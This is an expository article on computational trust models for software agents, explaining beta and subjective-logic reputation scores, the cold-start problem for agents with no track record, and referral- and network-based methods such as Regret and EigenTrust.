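# The Cold-Start Problem in Computational Trust: How Software Agents Judge Partners with No Track Record

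## How trust models score an agent from its past behaviour

Computational trust is the branch of computer science that studies how a software agent can estimate whether another agent will do what it has agreed to do. An agent is a program that acts for an owner, for example by buying a service, renting out storage, or hiring another program to do part of a job. Trust is a minor problem when one owner controls all the agents, but a serious one in an open multi-agent system, where agents with different owners can join and leave at any time and no single authority is in control. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) lists peer-to-peer networks, web services and electronic business among the examples. Because the owners have different aims, an agent may gain by delivering late, delivering something worthless, or taking payment and delivering nothing. Good trading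 rules, such as a well-designed auction, remove some of these incentives, but seldom all of them, and they often reduce efficiency. Each agent therefore still has to judge its partners, without enough information or computing time to work out what every one of them will do.

The trustor is the agent deciding whether to rely on another agent, the trustee. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Trust Management Systems* that these roles change with the situation. For example, a program may be the trustor when it buys and the trustee when it sells.

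Most of the literature defines trust narrowly as the trustor's subjective probability that the trustee will perform as expected. In the sociologist Diego Gambetta's well-known 1988 version, we trust people when we think they are likely enough to help us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that this probability is only the product of a structure of beliefs about the trustee's competence, willingness and motives. They argue that a trustor who doubts a partner's competence will take different precautions from one who doubts its goodwill, even if the probability is the same.

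In *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) gave trust numerical values that an artificial agent could calculate with, and tried them out in a testbed of simple trusting agents. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification*, treated trust as a mental state and a social relation. Meanwhile, online markets had begun to publish ratings of their traders. eBay simply added the ratings up, and around 2000 several research groups proposed more elaborate formulas. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) considered most of these formulas intuitive and ad hoc, and replaced them with a standard statistical method. Probabilistic models became common over the following decade. A later version by Jøsang and Haller accepts ratings on a scale of several grades, but Yu and colleagues found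 that the original, which has only two outcomes, was more widely adopted in practice.

### From outcomes to a score

Suppose a trustor has dealt with a trustee ten times, and eight dealings went well and two went badly. This record is the trustor's direct evidence. The beta model puts the trustee's reliability slightly below the obvious estimate of 8/10, or 0.8.

Let p be the unknown chance that the trustee performs well in any one dealing. Before the first dealing the trustor treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so that a graph of its beliefs about p is a flat line. Each good outcome multiplies the height of the graph at every point by p, which raises the right-hand side relative to the left, and each bad outcome multiplies it by 1 − p, which does the reverse. After r good and s bad outcomes the curve is proportional to

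p^r × (1 − p)^s

and statisticians call this the beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The trustor needs a single number for its decision and takes the average of the distribution:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

For eight good and two bad outcomes the score is 9/12, or 0.75.

The extra 1 in the numerator and 2 in the denominator come from the flat starting distribution. Wang and Singh, in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, identify them with Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for estimating a probability from a few observations. After one good outcome and no bad ones, the raw frequency of good outcomes is 1, which would imply that the trustee never fails, whereas the rule gives 2/3. The correction shrinks as the record grows. With eighty good outcomes and twenty bad ones, the rule gives 0.794, close to the raw frequency of 0.8.

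Jøsang and Ismail added refinements that real trading calls for. A buyer who is half satisfied can enter 0.5 on the good side and 0.5 on the bad side. A large transaction can carry more weight than a small one, so that a seller cannot build a good record out of trivial sales. Old outcomes can also count for less than recent ones. The trustor picks a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the whole record by it before entering each new outcome. With a factor of 0.9, the trustee with eight successes and two failures scores about 0.79 if the failures came first and about 0.66 if they came last. However, forgetting limits how much evidence a trustor can hold. At 0.9, the record never counts for more than ten outcomes, so even a trustee that never fails cannot score above 11/12.

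### Opinions and the base rate

A trustee with two good outcomes and no bad ones scores (2 + 1)/(2 + 0 + 2) = 0.75, the same as the trustee with eight good outcomes and two bad ones, although the trustor knows far less about the first. Marsh had already insisted that not trusting an agent differs from distrusting it, and a single number blurs that distinction.

Subjective logic, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, set out a year before the beta reputation system, keeps the two apart. It expresses the trustor's judgement as an opinion, which has three parts that sum to one:

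- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Eight good and two bad outcomes give a belief of 0.667, a disbelief of 0.167 and an uncertainty of 0.167. A fourth number, the base rate, is the trust that the trustor assumes before any evidence about the individual arrives. It determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the trustee's favour:

score = belief + base rate × uncertainty

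With a base rate of 0.5, this comes to 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.167 = 0.75, the same score as in the beta model. The two scores match because Jøsang made that a requirement when he derived the three formulas. He also required belief to grow with good outcomes, disbelief to grow with bad ones, and uncertainty to shrink as evidence of either kind comes in. An opinion and a pair of counts therefore hold the same information, and a program can convert either one into the other.

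| Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score (base rate 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.794 |

When two scores are equal, Jøsang ranks the less uncertain opinion higher, so a trustee with ten dealings ranks above one with two. He supports this by citing an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, even though the chance of each is one third if nothing is known about the mixture. The experiment is evidence of what people prefer, but it doesn't test whether an agent with the same preference earns more.

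The base rate of 0.5 comes from counting possible outcomes. There are two, good and bad, and a trustor with no reason to favour either gives each a probability of one half. Jøsang originally called this quantity "relative atomicity". *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) calls it the base rate and calls the score the "projected probability". The mathematics also allows other base rates. For any base rate a, the score is (r + 2a)/(r + s + 2), so the base rate has the same weight as two imaginary outcomes added to the real ones. Before the first dealing, the score equals the base rate. For the trustee with eight successes and two failures, a base rate of 0.9 gives a score of 0.817 and a base rate of 0.1 gives 0.683. After a hundred dealings in the same proportion, the gap would be less than 0.02.

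Wang and Singh accept Jøsang's division into belief, disbelief and uncertainty but reject his way of measuring uncertainty. His measure depends only on the number of outcomes, so a trustor is as uncertain after four successes as after two successes and two failures. This seems wrong, since the evidence in the second record conflicts. Wang and Singh instead measure how far the curve of beliefs about p has moved from the flat line at which it started. They define certainty as half the area between the curve and the line, and uncertainty as one minus certainty. On this measure, four dealings give a certainty of 0.54 if all went the same way and 0.29 if they split evenly, while Jøsang's formula gives 0.67 in both cases. For eight successes and two failures, the certainty is about 0.52, against 0.83 by Jøsang's formula. The choice of measure does not change the beta score, so it matters mainly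 to a trustor that uses uncertainty for something else, such as deciding whether to look for more evidence.

### Adding what witnesses saw

In a large system, two given agents may rarely meet, so a trustor often has little direct experience of a trustee. It can then ask witnesses, which are other agents that report their own experience of the trustee. A trustee's reputation is an estimate built from these reports. Some markets, such as eBay, run a central service that collects the reports and publishes the result. Elsewhere, each agent has to gather reports itself.

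If the witnesses are honest and judge by the same standard as the trustor, the trustor can add their counts of good and bad outcomes to its own, in any order. Suppose the trustor has had eight good and two bad dealings with the trustee, and a witness has had twelve good and three bad. Together they have seen twenty good outcomes and five bad ones. The pooled opinion has a belief of 0.741, a disbelief of 0.185 and an uncertainty of 0.074, and the score is 21/27, or 0.778. Jøsang describes the result as the judgement of an imaginary observer who was present at every dealing.

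The pooled score is higher than the trustor's own 0.75 or the witness's 0.765 because both had seen the trustee succeed four times in five, and the pull towards the middle weakens with more evidence. An average of the two scores would have missed this effect, and it would have given a witness with one dealing as much weight as a witness with a thousand. Many models still average the trustor's own estimate with the trustee's reputation. Yu and colleagues found that those with a fixed weight mostly set it at one half, and they regard a fixed weight as a poor strategy in general. They cite experiments by Barber and Kim, which found that without biased reports, a trustor's own evidence worked best in the long run, while other agents' reports gave it an accurate picture sooner. Adding the counts handles this shift automatically, because the trustor's own count grows with every dealing and eventually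 outweighs a fixed stock of reports.

Pooling requires the reports to be independent and honest. If two witnesses repeat what they heard from a third, the trustor counts the same dealings twice and ends up more certain than the evidence allows, so witnesses should report only what they have experienced first-hand. If the trustor doubts a witness, it can use subjective logic's discounting operation to turn part of the report into uncertainty before adding it to the others.

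### Choosing a partner

The trustor scores every candidate and picks the one with the highest score. If a second provider has seventeen good outcomes and three bad, its score is 18/22, or 0.818, and it wins the job over the provider with eight and two. Yu and colleagues describe this rule as a consensus among researchers on multi-agent trust, and most existing models follow it. It makes sense for an individual trustor trying to keep its risk low, and it ought to help the system as a whole, since reliable agents get more work and unreliable ones get less. The usual version assumes that a trustee can serve any number of customers at once without a loss of quality, which no popular supplier can do. A trustor may also set a minimum score and decline to deal if no candidate reaches it. Marsh's account included such thresholds, which could vary with the agent and the circumstances.

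### Records and identities

All these counts belong to an identity, meaning the name, account or cryptographic key by which others recognise an agent across dealings. In an open system, an agent may be able to change its identity. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller that supplies poor goods, leaves as soon as it has its money, and later rejoins without penalty. This is called whitewashing. The agent drops an identity with a bad record and returns as a newcomer, meaning an agent with no history. With a base rate of 0.5, a seller with two good outcomes and eight bad ones scores 0.25, and taking a new name raises its score to 0.5.

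One party may also secretly run many identities at once, called Sybil identities, and have them praise one another. A few accomplices can do much the same. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 dollars. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly through honest sales and partly by rating each other favourably. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious just before paying.

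The beta model itself has no defence against agents that change their names. Jøsang and Ismail assume that agents are authenticated and cannot change identity. If that assumption fails, a trustor cannot tell a cheat returning under a new name from an honest newcomer, because neither has any recorded positive or negative feedback (r = s = 0).

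## What goes wrong when there is no past behaviour to score

When r and s are both zero, the formulas return only the base rate. The trustor chose that number before the trustee arrived, so it carries no information about the trustee. With a base rate of 0.5, a provider that will succeed nine times in ten gets the same score as one that will take every payment and deliver nothing.

A trust model faces a cold start when it has to judge a trustee about which it has no direct evidence and no reports. In *Stage*, Şensoy, Yilmaz and Norman (2016) observe that existing models then usually assume all agents are equally trustworthy, an assumption they call naive.

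### Who is a stranger to whom

Player and Griffiths (2017) point out in *Using Tags To Bootstrap Stereotypes And Trust* that an agent joining a system does not know whom to trust, and the other agents do not know whether to trust it. These two problems need separate treatment because different information is available for each. The lack of past behaviour affects every agent at once in a new society, such as a marketplace on its opening day, and in a group that forms for one job and then breaks up.

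| Situation | Trustor's own record | Witness reports | Social ties | Traits (visible properties such as owner or role) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New society, nobody has met | None | None | None between agents, though their owners may know each other | Visible, but nobody knows which ones predict behaviour |
| New trustee in an old society | None | None | Usually none, except through its owner | Visible, and trustors remember how similar agents behaved |
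| New trustor among established agents | None | Many, from witnesses it does not know | Usually none | Visible, but the trustor has no experience to interpret them with |
| Short-lived group | None for most members | Few, since earlier partners are now elsewhere | Roles within the group | Visible, and members bring experience from earlier groups |

A new trustor among established agents is not strictly in a cold start, because reports exist, but it ends up in one if it cannot use them. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from x402, a payment system through which AI agents buy online services. Its method rates providers separately for each buyer, starting from the providers that the buyer already pays, moving to other buyers who pay the same providers, and then looking at where else those buyers spend money. A buyer that has paid nobody has no starting point, so every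 provider is unrated for it, even though the public ledger holds 66 million payments. A single payment is enough to start the method. A new provider stays unrated for a given buyer until another buyer with a provider in common pays it.

Members of short-lived groups may have plenty of experience, but with agents who are no longer around. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Lygizou and Kalles, 2025) describes agents that have dealt with their previous neighbours but have no connection to their new ones. A new society gets over its cold start as records build up, but in a series of short-lived groups the problem returns with each new group.

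### The score hides ignorance

An agent with fifty good outcomes and fifty bad ones scores 51/102, or 0.5, the same as a stranger. But its uncertainty is 2/102, or about 0.02, while the stranger's is 1.

For the stranger, the trustor's curve of beliefs about p is still flat, so there is a 40 percent chance that the true success rate is above 0.6. For the agent with a hundred outcomes, that chance is about 2 percent. If the trustor needs a partner only once and cares only about the average result, the two are equally good bets. They are not equally good over a long series of dealings, because the stranger may turn out to be worth keeping and the other agent almost certainly won't.

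*State of the art of Trust and Reputation Systems in E-Commerce Context* (2017) notes a related confusion with newcomers' low starting scores, which can mean either no reputation or a bad one, depending on the model's threshold. An early model by Bin Yu and Munindar Singh avoided this by starting newcomers with uncertainty instead of total disbelief. Subjective logic does the same. But recording uncertainty affects the choice of partner only if the trustor uses it, and the usual rule uses only the score. Jøsang's tie-break does use uncertainty, but it favours the less uncertain agent, which here is the one known to fail half the time, over the stranger.

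### Selection locks strangers out

Suppose a trustor has one established partner, with six good outcomes and four bad. This incumbent scores 7/12, or 0.583. A stranger whose true success rate is 0.9 scores 0.5. The trustor picks the partner with the higher score, so it deals with the incumbent and records the outcome. The stranger's score stays at 0.5 because only dealing with the stranger could change it. As long as the incumbent's score stays above 0.5, the trustor keeps choosing it and never learns that the stranger is more reliable.

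The lock-out can end by chance. If the incumbent's true success rate is 0.6, an unlucky run might bring its score below 0.5. The incumbent now has six successes and four failures, so its failures must gain three on its successes to outnumber them. The chance that failures ever gain one is 0.4/0.6, and the chance that they ever gain three is the cube of that, about 30 percent. In the other 70 percent of cases, the trustor never tries the stranger and gets about 60 successes per hundred dealings instead of the 90 the stranger would have delivered.

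A trustor that underrates a partner stops dealing with it, so the score stays wrong, whereas an overrated partner keeps getting work and its failures bring the score down. Even a stranger that gets a first job is at risk. If its true success rate is 0.9, it has a one in ten chance of failing that job, in which case its score drops to 1/3 and the trustor goes back to the incumbent.

Player and Griffiths describe the same problem in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Trust and Stereotype Assessment*. Once an agent knows a partner that scores above the default value for unknown agents, it stays with that partner and never learns about the others. Player and Griffiths attribute this to self-interest, since an agent has no immediate reason to accept a worse-looking offer just to learn more. In the simulations in their 2017 paper, agents that explored too little quickly settled on the best partners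 they could identify and never learned accurately how the rest behaved, which hurt their later choices.

Sharing information may spread the problem, because trustors who pool their records all see the same incumbent at the top. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. It studied language-model agents that made choices under the influence of earlier agents' choices. An option's market share among the first thirty agents predicted its later share better than its intrinsic appeal did in 12 of 13 models when the influence was weak, and in all 13 when it was strong. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B, later shares had a correlation of 0.998 with early shares and only 0.118 with intrinsic appeal. These agents were following popularity, not records of good and bad outcomes, so the result supports the lock-out only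 by analogy.

The lock-out also depends on the incumbent being available, and real suppliers run out of capacity. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites economist Amanda Pallais's work measuring the exclusion of human workers without a track record, but found that new carriers escaped this exclusion in its own simulated freight market, where the shippers were language models. Carriers sometimes rejected the loads offered to them, and those rejections gave entrants their first trials without any subsidy. New suppliers should therefore get a first trial more easily when the best suppliers are often busy than when those suppliers can copy themselves to meet demand, as software often can.

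### Turnover outruns learning

Even if trustors chose their partners at random, they might not learn fast enough. Suppose a market has 20 trustors and 500 trustees, each trustor has a 0.8 probability of dealing with a trustee in any given round, and trustees stay for ten rounds on average. The trustors average 20 × 0.8 = 16 dealings per round, or 0.032 per trustee, so an average trustee takes part in 0.32 dealings before it leaves.

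If trustors chose partners at random, about three trustees in four would leave without having dealt with anyone. A given trustor and trustee would have an expected 0.016 dealings with each other, so a trustor would almost never meet the same partner twice. A trustee would have to stay for more than 300 rounds to collect the ten outcomes that bring Jøsang's uncertainty down to 0.167. Choosing by score makes matters worse for most trustees, because it concentrates the same sixteen dealings on a few high-scoring trustees.

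The outcome depends heavily on the ratio of trustors to trustees. In one of Player and Griffiths' simulations, 20 trustors faced 80 trustees, each with a one-in-ten chance of replacement per round. If every trustor deals once a round, a trustee has an average of 2.5 dealings before it is replaced. That is still little evidence, but it is eight times as much, and it may be enough to expose a partner that always fails.

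Real markets of AI agents also have high turnover, at least among buyers. Ramji and colleagues counted 136,646 buyers on x402 in the 90 days to June 21, 2026. Only 3,656, fewer than 3 percent, paid anyone in the following 30 days. Just over half of all buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. These figures count each payment address as a buyer, but several agents can share an address, and one owner may use many. The figures therefore measure the turnover of identities better than the turnover of agents. Identities are what matter for a trust model, because records attach to them.

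### Asking others when nobody knows

A new trustor can make up for its lack of experience by asking witnesses, but a new trustee has no witnesses. Every agent the trustor asks has zero good and zero bad outcomes to report, so the pooled counts are zero and the uncertainty is still 1. Aref (2018), in *Trust Evaluation and Establishment for Multi-Agent Systems*, explains that many trust models turn to other sources because direct experience cannot predict the behaviour of a trustee that the trustor has never met. Reports from other agents help only if at least one of them has met the trustee, and none will have if selection by score has kept them all away from it.

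A trustor that asks witnesses for scores, but not for the number of interactions behind them, can mistake a lack of evidence for evidence. If twenty witnesses that have never met the trustee all answer 0.5, the average looks like broad agreement that the trustee is mediocre. To avoid this, witnesses have to report their interaction counts, or at least their uncertainty.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, measured how many agents had any feedback in ERC-8004, a protocol that lets AI agents register identities on a blockchain and lets clients post public feedback about them. By May 13, 2026, slightly under 5 percent of registered agents had feedback on Ethereum (1,559 of 32,343) and on BNB Smart Chain (4,310 of 90,145), compared with 56 percent on Base (28,592 of 50,985). Agents with feedback had between two and seven records each on average. These figures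 overstate how many agents without feedback were looking for work, because most registrations were placeholders. Only 3 to 15 percent of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that declared a service.

### No default score is neutral

A stranger's score is the base rate, so raising the base rate gives good newcomers a chance, but it also gives cheats one. Suppose the trustor raises it to 0.9. The incumbent with six good and four bad outcomes now scores 0.65, so any stranger outranks it. If the trustor picks a cheat, the cheat's score falls to 1.8/3, or 0.6, after one failure, and the trustor returns to the incumbent. By then the cheat has taken one payment, and it can get back to 0.9 by changing its name. If trustors keep separate records, it can cheat each of them once before it needs a new name.

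With a base rate of 0.1, the cheat gains nothing by returning, but a good newcomer can't get started, because it scores the same as an agent with one good outcome and nine bad ones. *A New Approach to Cold Start in Peer to Peer File Sharing* (2009) describes this problem in a network whose users both supply and request files. To discourage whitewashing, the network gives every newcomer the minimum score. Nobody wants to download from a newcomer, because better-rated users almost always have the same file. Nobody will send her files either, because her score is the same as that of a free rider, a user who takes files and supplies none. She can improve her score only by dealing with others, so it stays at the minimum. The argument depends on the network being old and having many well-rated users. In a young network, where most users are still near the minimum, a newcomer would stand out less.

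A compromise is to give the newcomer the average reputation of existing members, as *A Robust Model for Trust Evaluation during Interactions between Agents* (2021) does. This is a sensible estimate if newcomers resemble existing members, but they may well be worse, since members with bad records, unlike those with good ones, have a reason to return as newcomers. The starting score also affects who enters or returns, so a trustor cannot work out the right value from past averages alone. Nor does the average remove the lock-out, because a trustor will still prefer any incumbent with an above-average score to a newcomer.

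Lygizou and Kalles try to avoid this problem by letting providers judge their own ability. In their model, a trustor broadcasts a request, and each provider uses its own stored record to decide whether it is good enough to take the job. With a new customer, a provider starts from its average performance on the same task for other customers, so an experienced provider avoids the cold start when it moves to a new setting. A provider that has never done the task must start from a preset value. In Lygizou and Kalles's earlier experiments, the model coped less well with changes in the population of providers than FIRE, a well-known model in which trustors choose the provider. The approach also assumes that providers are honest about their own ability, which an open system cannot guarantee.

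### Thin, false and outdated records

Three other problems resemble the cold start and often occur alongside it, but in each of them the trustor has something to work with.

Data is sparse when the record is short, as it is for the many pairs on x402 with a single payment between them. The resulting score is a poor estimate, but it still depends on what the trustee did, and statistical methods can use the few observations efficiently.

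When witnesses lie, a trustor has a record, but it is false. The trustor can compare reports, look for suspicious patterns and discount witnesses it doubts. Removing false reports can still leave it with a cold start. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers on ERC-8004 that showed signs of coordinated Sybil behaviour and removed their feedback. This left 15.8 percent of rated agents on Ethereum with no valid feedback, 77.9 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 percent on Base. Base had looked by far the best supplied with feedback of the three, but after the removal only about 7 percent of its registered agents still had a usable report.

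When a trustee changes its behaviour, an accurate record of its past no longer describes it. The usual remedy is to give old outcomes less weight or to drop them after a fixed time. Lygizou and Kalles consider a fixed rate of forgetting ineffective, because agents change at different speeds and at different times. Forgetting also destroys evidence about agents that have not changed. Ramji and colleagues tested their method with payment histories of different lengths on 813 buyers that later paid a new provider. With 90 days of payments, the method could rate the provider that the buyer went on to choose in 90.7 percent of cases. With 15 days, this fell to 70.5 percent, and in the remaining cases the method had no rating for the chosen provider, as if it were a newcomer.

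### The same name in recommender systems

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, also have a cold-start problem. Schein, Popescul and Pennock's *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations* describes it as the task of recommending items that no one in the community has rated yet. Collaborative filtering, a common method, suggests to each user what others with similar past ratings liked. It cannot recommend an item without ratings, just as a trust model cannot score a trustee without a record. A new item corresponds to a new trustee, a new user to a new trustor, and a newly opened service to a new society.

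Many of the remedies used in recommender systems also have counterparts in trust models. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) surveys methods that use item content, graph links, information from other domains and, most recently, the general knowledge in language models. For trust, the nearest equivalents of the first three are traits, social ties and records from other markets. *A First Principles Approach to Trust-Based Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (2024) describes a popular remedy that is harder to borrow, in which recommenders help a new user by consulting the people that user trusts. One such recommender, TrustWalker, takes a random walk through this trust network to find useful ratings. These methods need data on who trusts whom at the outset, which is what a trust model has to find out.

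The trust problem is harder in other ways too. A film does not change its behaviour once it has been recommended, and a user who dislikes it has usually lost only an evening. A trustee, however, may choose its visible traits to attract customers, keep the payment and return under another name. Recommenders also tend to have a single operator, who can show a new film to a few users to collect its first ratings, but nobody has that power in an open multi-agent system. Player and Griffiths doubt that self-interested agents can be made to explore at all, because the agent that tries a stranger bears the whole loss if the result is bad, while every agent that hears about the result benefits.

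## Inferring trust from social networks and trusted roots

A trustor with no record of a trustee may still know an agent that has dealt with the trustee or works closely with it. Trust among agents forms a network, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the first trusts the second to some degree. The trustor can search this network for a route to the trustee. Four well-known methods from the 2000s do this in different ways.

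### Asking acquaintances for referrals

Witness reports help only if the trustor can find the witnesses, and an open system has no directory of who has dealt with whom. Yu and Singh (2002), in *An Evidential Model of Distributed Reputation Management*, let agents find witnesses by asking around. Each agent keeps a list of acquaintances and treats a few of them as neighbours, which are the ones it contacts and refers others to. To judge a stranger, the trustor goes through these steps:

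1. If the stranger is already an acquaintance, the trustor uses its own record and asks nobody.
2. Otherwise, it asks its neighbours.
3. A neighbour that has dealt with the stranger reports its own experience. One that has not may name other agents to ask, up to a fixed number called the branching factor.
4. The trustor chooses which of these agents to ask, and they answer or name others in turn.
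5. A chain of referrals ends when an agent gives a report, when an agent has neither a report nor a name to offer, or when the chain reaches a depth limit, which was six in the simulations.

Agents report only their own experiences, and the trustor ignores referrals to agents it has already reached, so no witness counts twice. The trustor then combines the reports and deals with the stranger if belief exceeds disbelief by at least a chosen threshold.

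Yu and Singh (2003), in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, measured what share of the existing witnesses such a search finds. They arranged 100 agents in a ring, each with the four nearest agents as its neighbours. With a branching factor of four and a depth limit of six, searches found about 10 percent of the witnesses at the start and 50 percent after 15,000 rounds. The initial figure was low partly because six steps between nearest neighbours reach at most 24 of the other 99 agents. Over time, agents replaced some neighbours with more useful acquaintances, which presumably created short cuts across the ring.

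Extra witnesses improved the estimates only slightly. After 5,000 rounds, going from one witness to six reduced the average error from 20 to 17 percent, so a trustor facing a stranger gets most of the benefit from the first witness.

### Combining reports along a path

A report from a partly trusted source should count for less than the trustor's own experience. Early models expressed trust as a single number and multiplied the numbers along the path from one agent to another. If Alice trusts Bob at 0.8 and Bob trusts Charlie at 0.7, Alice trusts Charlie at 0.56. But if Alice trusts Bob at only 0.1 and he trusts Charlie at 0.9, the product is 0.09, which looks like strong distrust of Charlie even though Alice only has a reason to ignore Bob.

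In *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System*, Wang and Singh (2006) replaced the multiplication with two operators on opinions. Concatenation carries a report along a path, and aggregation merges the results from separate paths. In *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks*, Hang, Wang and Singh kept the aggregation operator and proposed a new concatenation operator, which works directly on the counts of good and bad outcomes.

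Suppose Alice's belief in Bob is 0.6, and Bob reports ten good and ten bad dealings with a stranger. Her belief in Carol is 0.9, and Carol reports twenty good dealings and no bad ones.

1. Concatenation: Alice multiplies each witness's counts by her belief in that witness. Bob's report becomes six good and six bad outcomes, and Carol's becomes eighteen good and none bad.
2. Aggregation: Alice adds the results, which gives 24 good and six bad outcomes, or a beta score of 25/32 = 0.781.

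If Alice had no belief in Bob, his counts would shrink to zero, and his report would not change her trust in the stranger.

The method of discounting greatly affects how much weight Bob's report gets. The rule of Hang and colleagues multiplies his counts by 0.6, so his twenty dealings count as twelve. A thousand reported dealings would count as six hundred and outweigh almost anything Alice has seen herself. Jøsang's discounting operation instead multiplies Bob's belief and disbelief by 0.6 and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. His twenty dealings then count as 2.4 outcomes, and however many he reports, they never count as more than three. Jøsang's operation is therefore safer if Bob may be inventing his record, but it discards a lot of evidence if he is honest.

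Several paths can also lead to the same witness, whose evidence may then be counted more than once. In an example from Hang and colleagues, a witness's report of 50 good and 5 bad dealings reaches the trustor through three intermediaries, and the trustor's beliefs along these paths are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Multiplying the report by each belief and adding the results gives 100 good and 10 bad dealings, twice as many as the witness saw. Their third operator, selection, keeps only the path with the highest belief, which leaves 40 good and 4 bad. To apply it, the trustor must know which witness each report came from.

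### Judging an agent by the company it keeps

*Reputation and Social Network Analysis in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sabater and Sierra, 2002) describes a model called Regret that can use social ties even when no agent reports on the stranger. It relies on sociograms, each of which maps one kind of relation between agents, such as cooperation or trade.

Regret combines the trustor's direct experience with three social components. One is witness reputation, for which the trustor uses the sociogram to choose whom to ask. Agents in a close group tend to hold the same information, so the trustor asks a well-placed member of each group instead of everyone. Yu and Singh note that Regret uses fairly simple rules to decide whether to believe the witnesses and does not consider deception. Another component is system reputation, a default based on the stranger's role, such as seller.

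Neighbourhood reputation is the component that needs no reports. The trustor looks up the agents tied to the stranger and recalls its own experience with each. It then applies rules of the form "if this neighbour delivers good quality and the stranger cooperates closely with it, expect good quality from the stranger". The trustor gives a conclusion more weight if it knows the neighbour well and the tie between neighbour and stranger is strong.

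Inferring trust from social ties is the only one of the four methods that can produce an estimate for a trustee that has never dealt with anyone, such as a new branch of a familiar company, as long as it has a visible tie. However, it judges trustees by their associates. Good suppliers sometimes work for bad firms, and cheats have good reason to seek respectable partners. The model also starts from existing sociograms, which somebody would have to collect and keep up to date in an open system.

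### One score for the whole network

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents a method for file-sharing networks in which some users, or peers, send corrupt files. For every other peer j, each peer i subtracts its number of unsatisfactory downloads from its number of satisfactory ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides each result by the sum of all its results, so that its trust in all other peers adds up to one. The resulting value, c(i,j), is peer i's trust in peer j.

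Every peer also has a global score t(j), and the algorithm updates all the scores repeatedly until they stop changing:

new t(j) = (1 − a) × [sum over all peers i of c(i,j) × t(i)] + a × p(j)

In the sum, each peer passes its score to the peers it trusts, in proportion to how much it trusts them, so a good opinion from a high-scoring peer counts for more than one from a low-scoring peer. At every update, the last term returns a constant fraction a of the total score to the pre-trusted peers, a small set that the designers assume to be honest. If there are five of them, p(j) is 1/5 for each and zero for every other peer.

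Consider an example network with one pre-trusted peer P, two ordinary peers A and B, and a newcomer N, where a is 0.2. P places three quarters of its trust in A and one quarter in B. A trusts only B, and B trusts only P. The scores settle at 0.44 for P, 0.30 for B and 0.26 for A. B scores higher than A, although P trusts B less, because B also receives all the trust that A passes on.

In EigenTrust, the newcomer N scores exactly zero. No peer has downloaded from it and it is not pre-trusted, so both parts of the formula are zero at every update. A peer that has cheated all its partners also scores zero, because the algorithm discards negative totals, so the score does not distinguish a newcomer from a known cheat. Kamvar and colleagues address this by letting a downloader pick a zero-score peer 10 percent of the time, which is a deliberate trial rather than an inference from the network.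 When N chooses a peer, it has no downloads to base its trust on, so the algorithm has it trust the pre-trusted peers.

Pre-trusted peers also protect the scores against accomplices who rate only each other. If *a* were zero, any score that flowed into such a group would stay there. With *a* at 0.2, a fifth of it returns to the pre-trusted peers at each update. Pitsilis and Knapskog (2012), in *Social Trust as a solution to address sparsity-inherent problems of Recommender systems*, point out that EigenTrust gives a peer the same score whoever asks. In a referral search, by contrast, two trustors may reach different witnesses and come to different conclusions.

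### Does trust pass from one agent to the next?

These methods assume that if Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Charlie, Alice has some reason to trust Charlie. An earlier version of the operators paper, by Hang, Wang and Singh (2008), gives a counterexample in which Alice relies on Bob for computer work and Bob relies on Charlie for plumbing. This need not lead Alice to hire Charlie, because she has no reason to think Bob is a good judge of plumbers.

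Trust in someone's work, often called functional trust, is distinct from trust in their recommendations. Jøsang, in *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains*, draws the same distinction for digital certificates, separating trust that a cryptographic key belongs to its stated owner from trust in that owner to recommend other keys. A chain of recommendations needs recommendation trust at every link except the last, where the witness vouches for the trustee's work.

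Yu and Singh have each agent keep two ratings of every acquaintance, one for its services ("expertise") and one for its referrals ("sociability"). This is sound, but it creates a second cold-start problem. An agent may have bought from another a hundred times without ever following its referrals, so it has to assume a starting value for the other agent's sociability. In the 2003 simulations, this value was 0.5 for every agent.

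Inferring trust from another agent's experience is safest when both agents want similar things and the trustee treats them alike. Hang and colleagues limit their method to such cases and give the example of a hotel, which cannot install or remove a fountain for each guest. A software provider can easily treat customers differently, for example by serving well-connected buyers properly and cheating the rest. An honest report from a well-connected buyer would then mislead a buyer with few connections.

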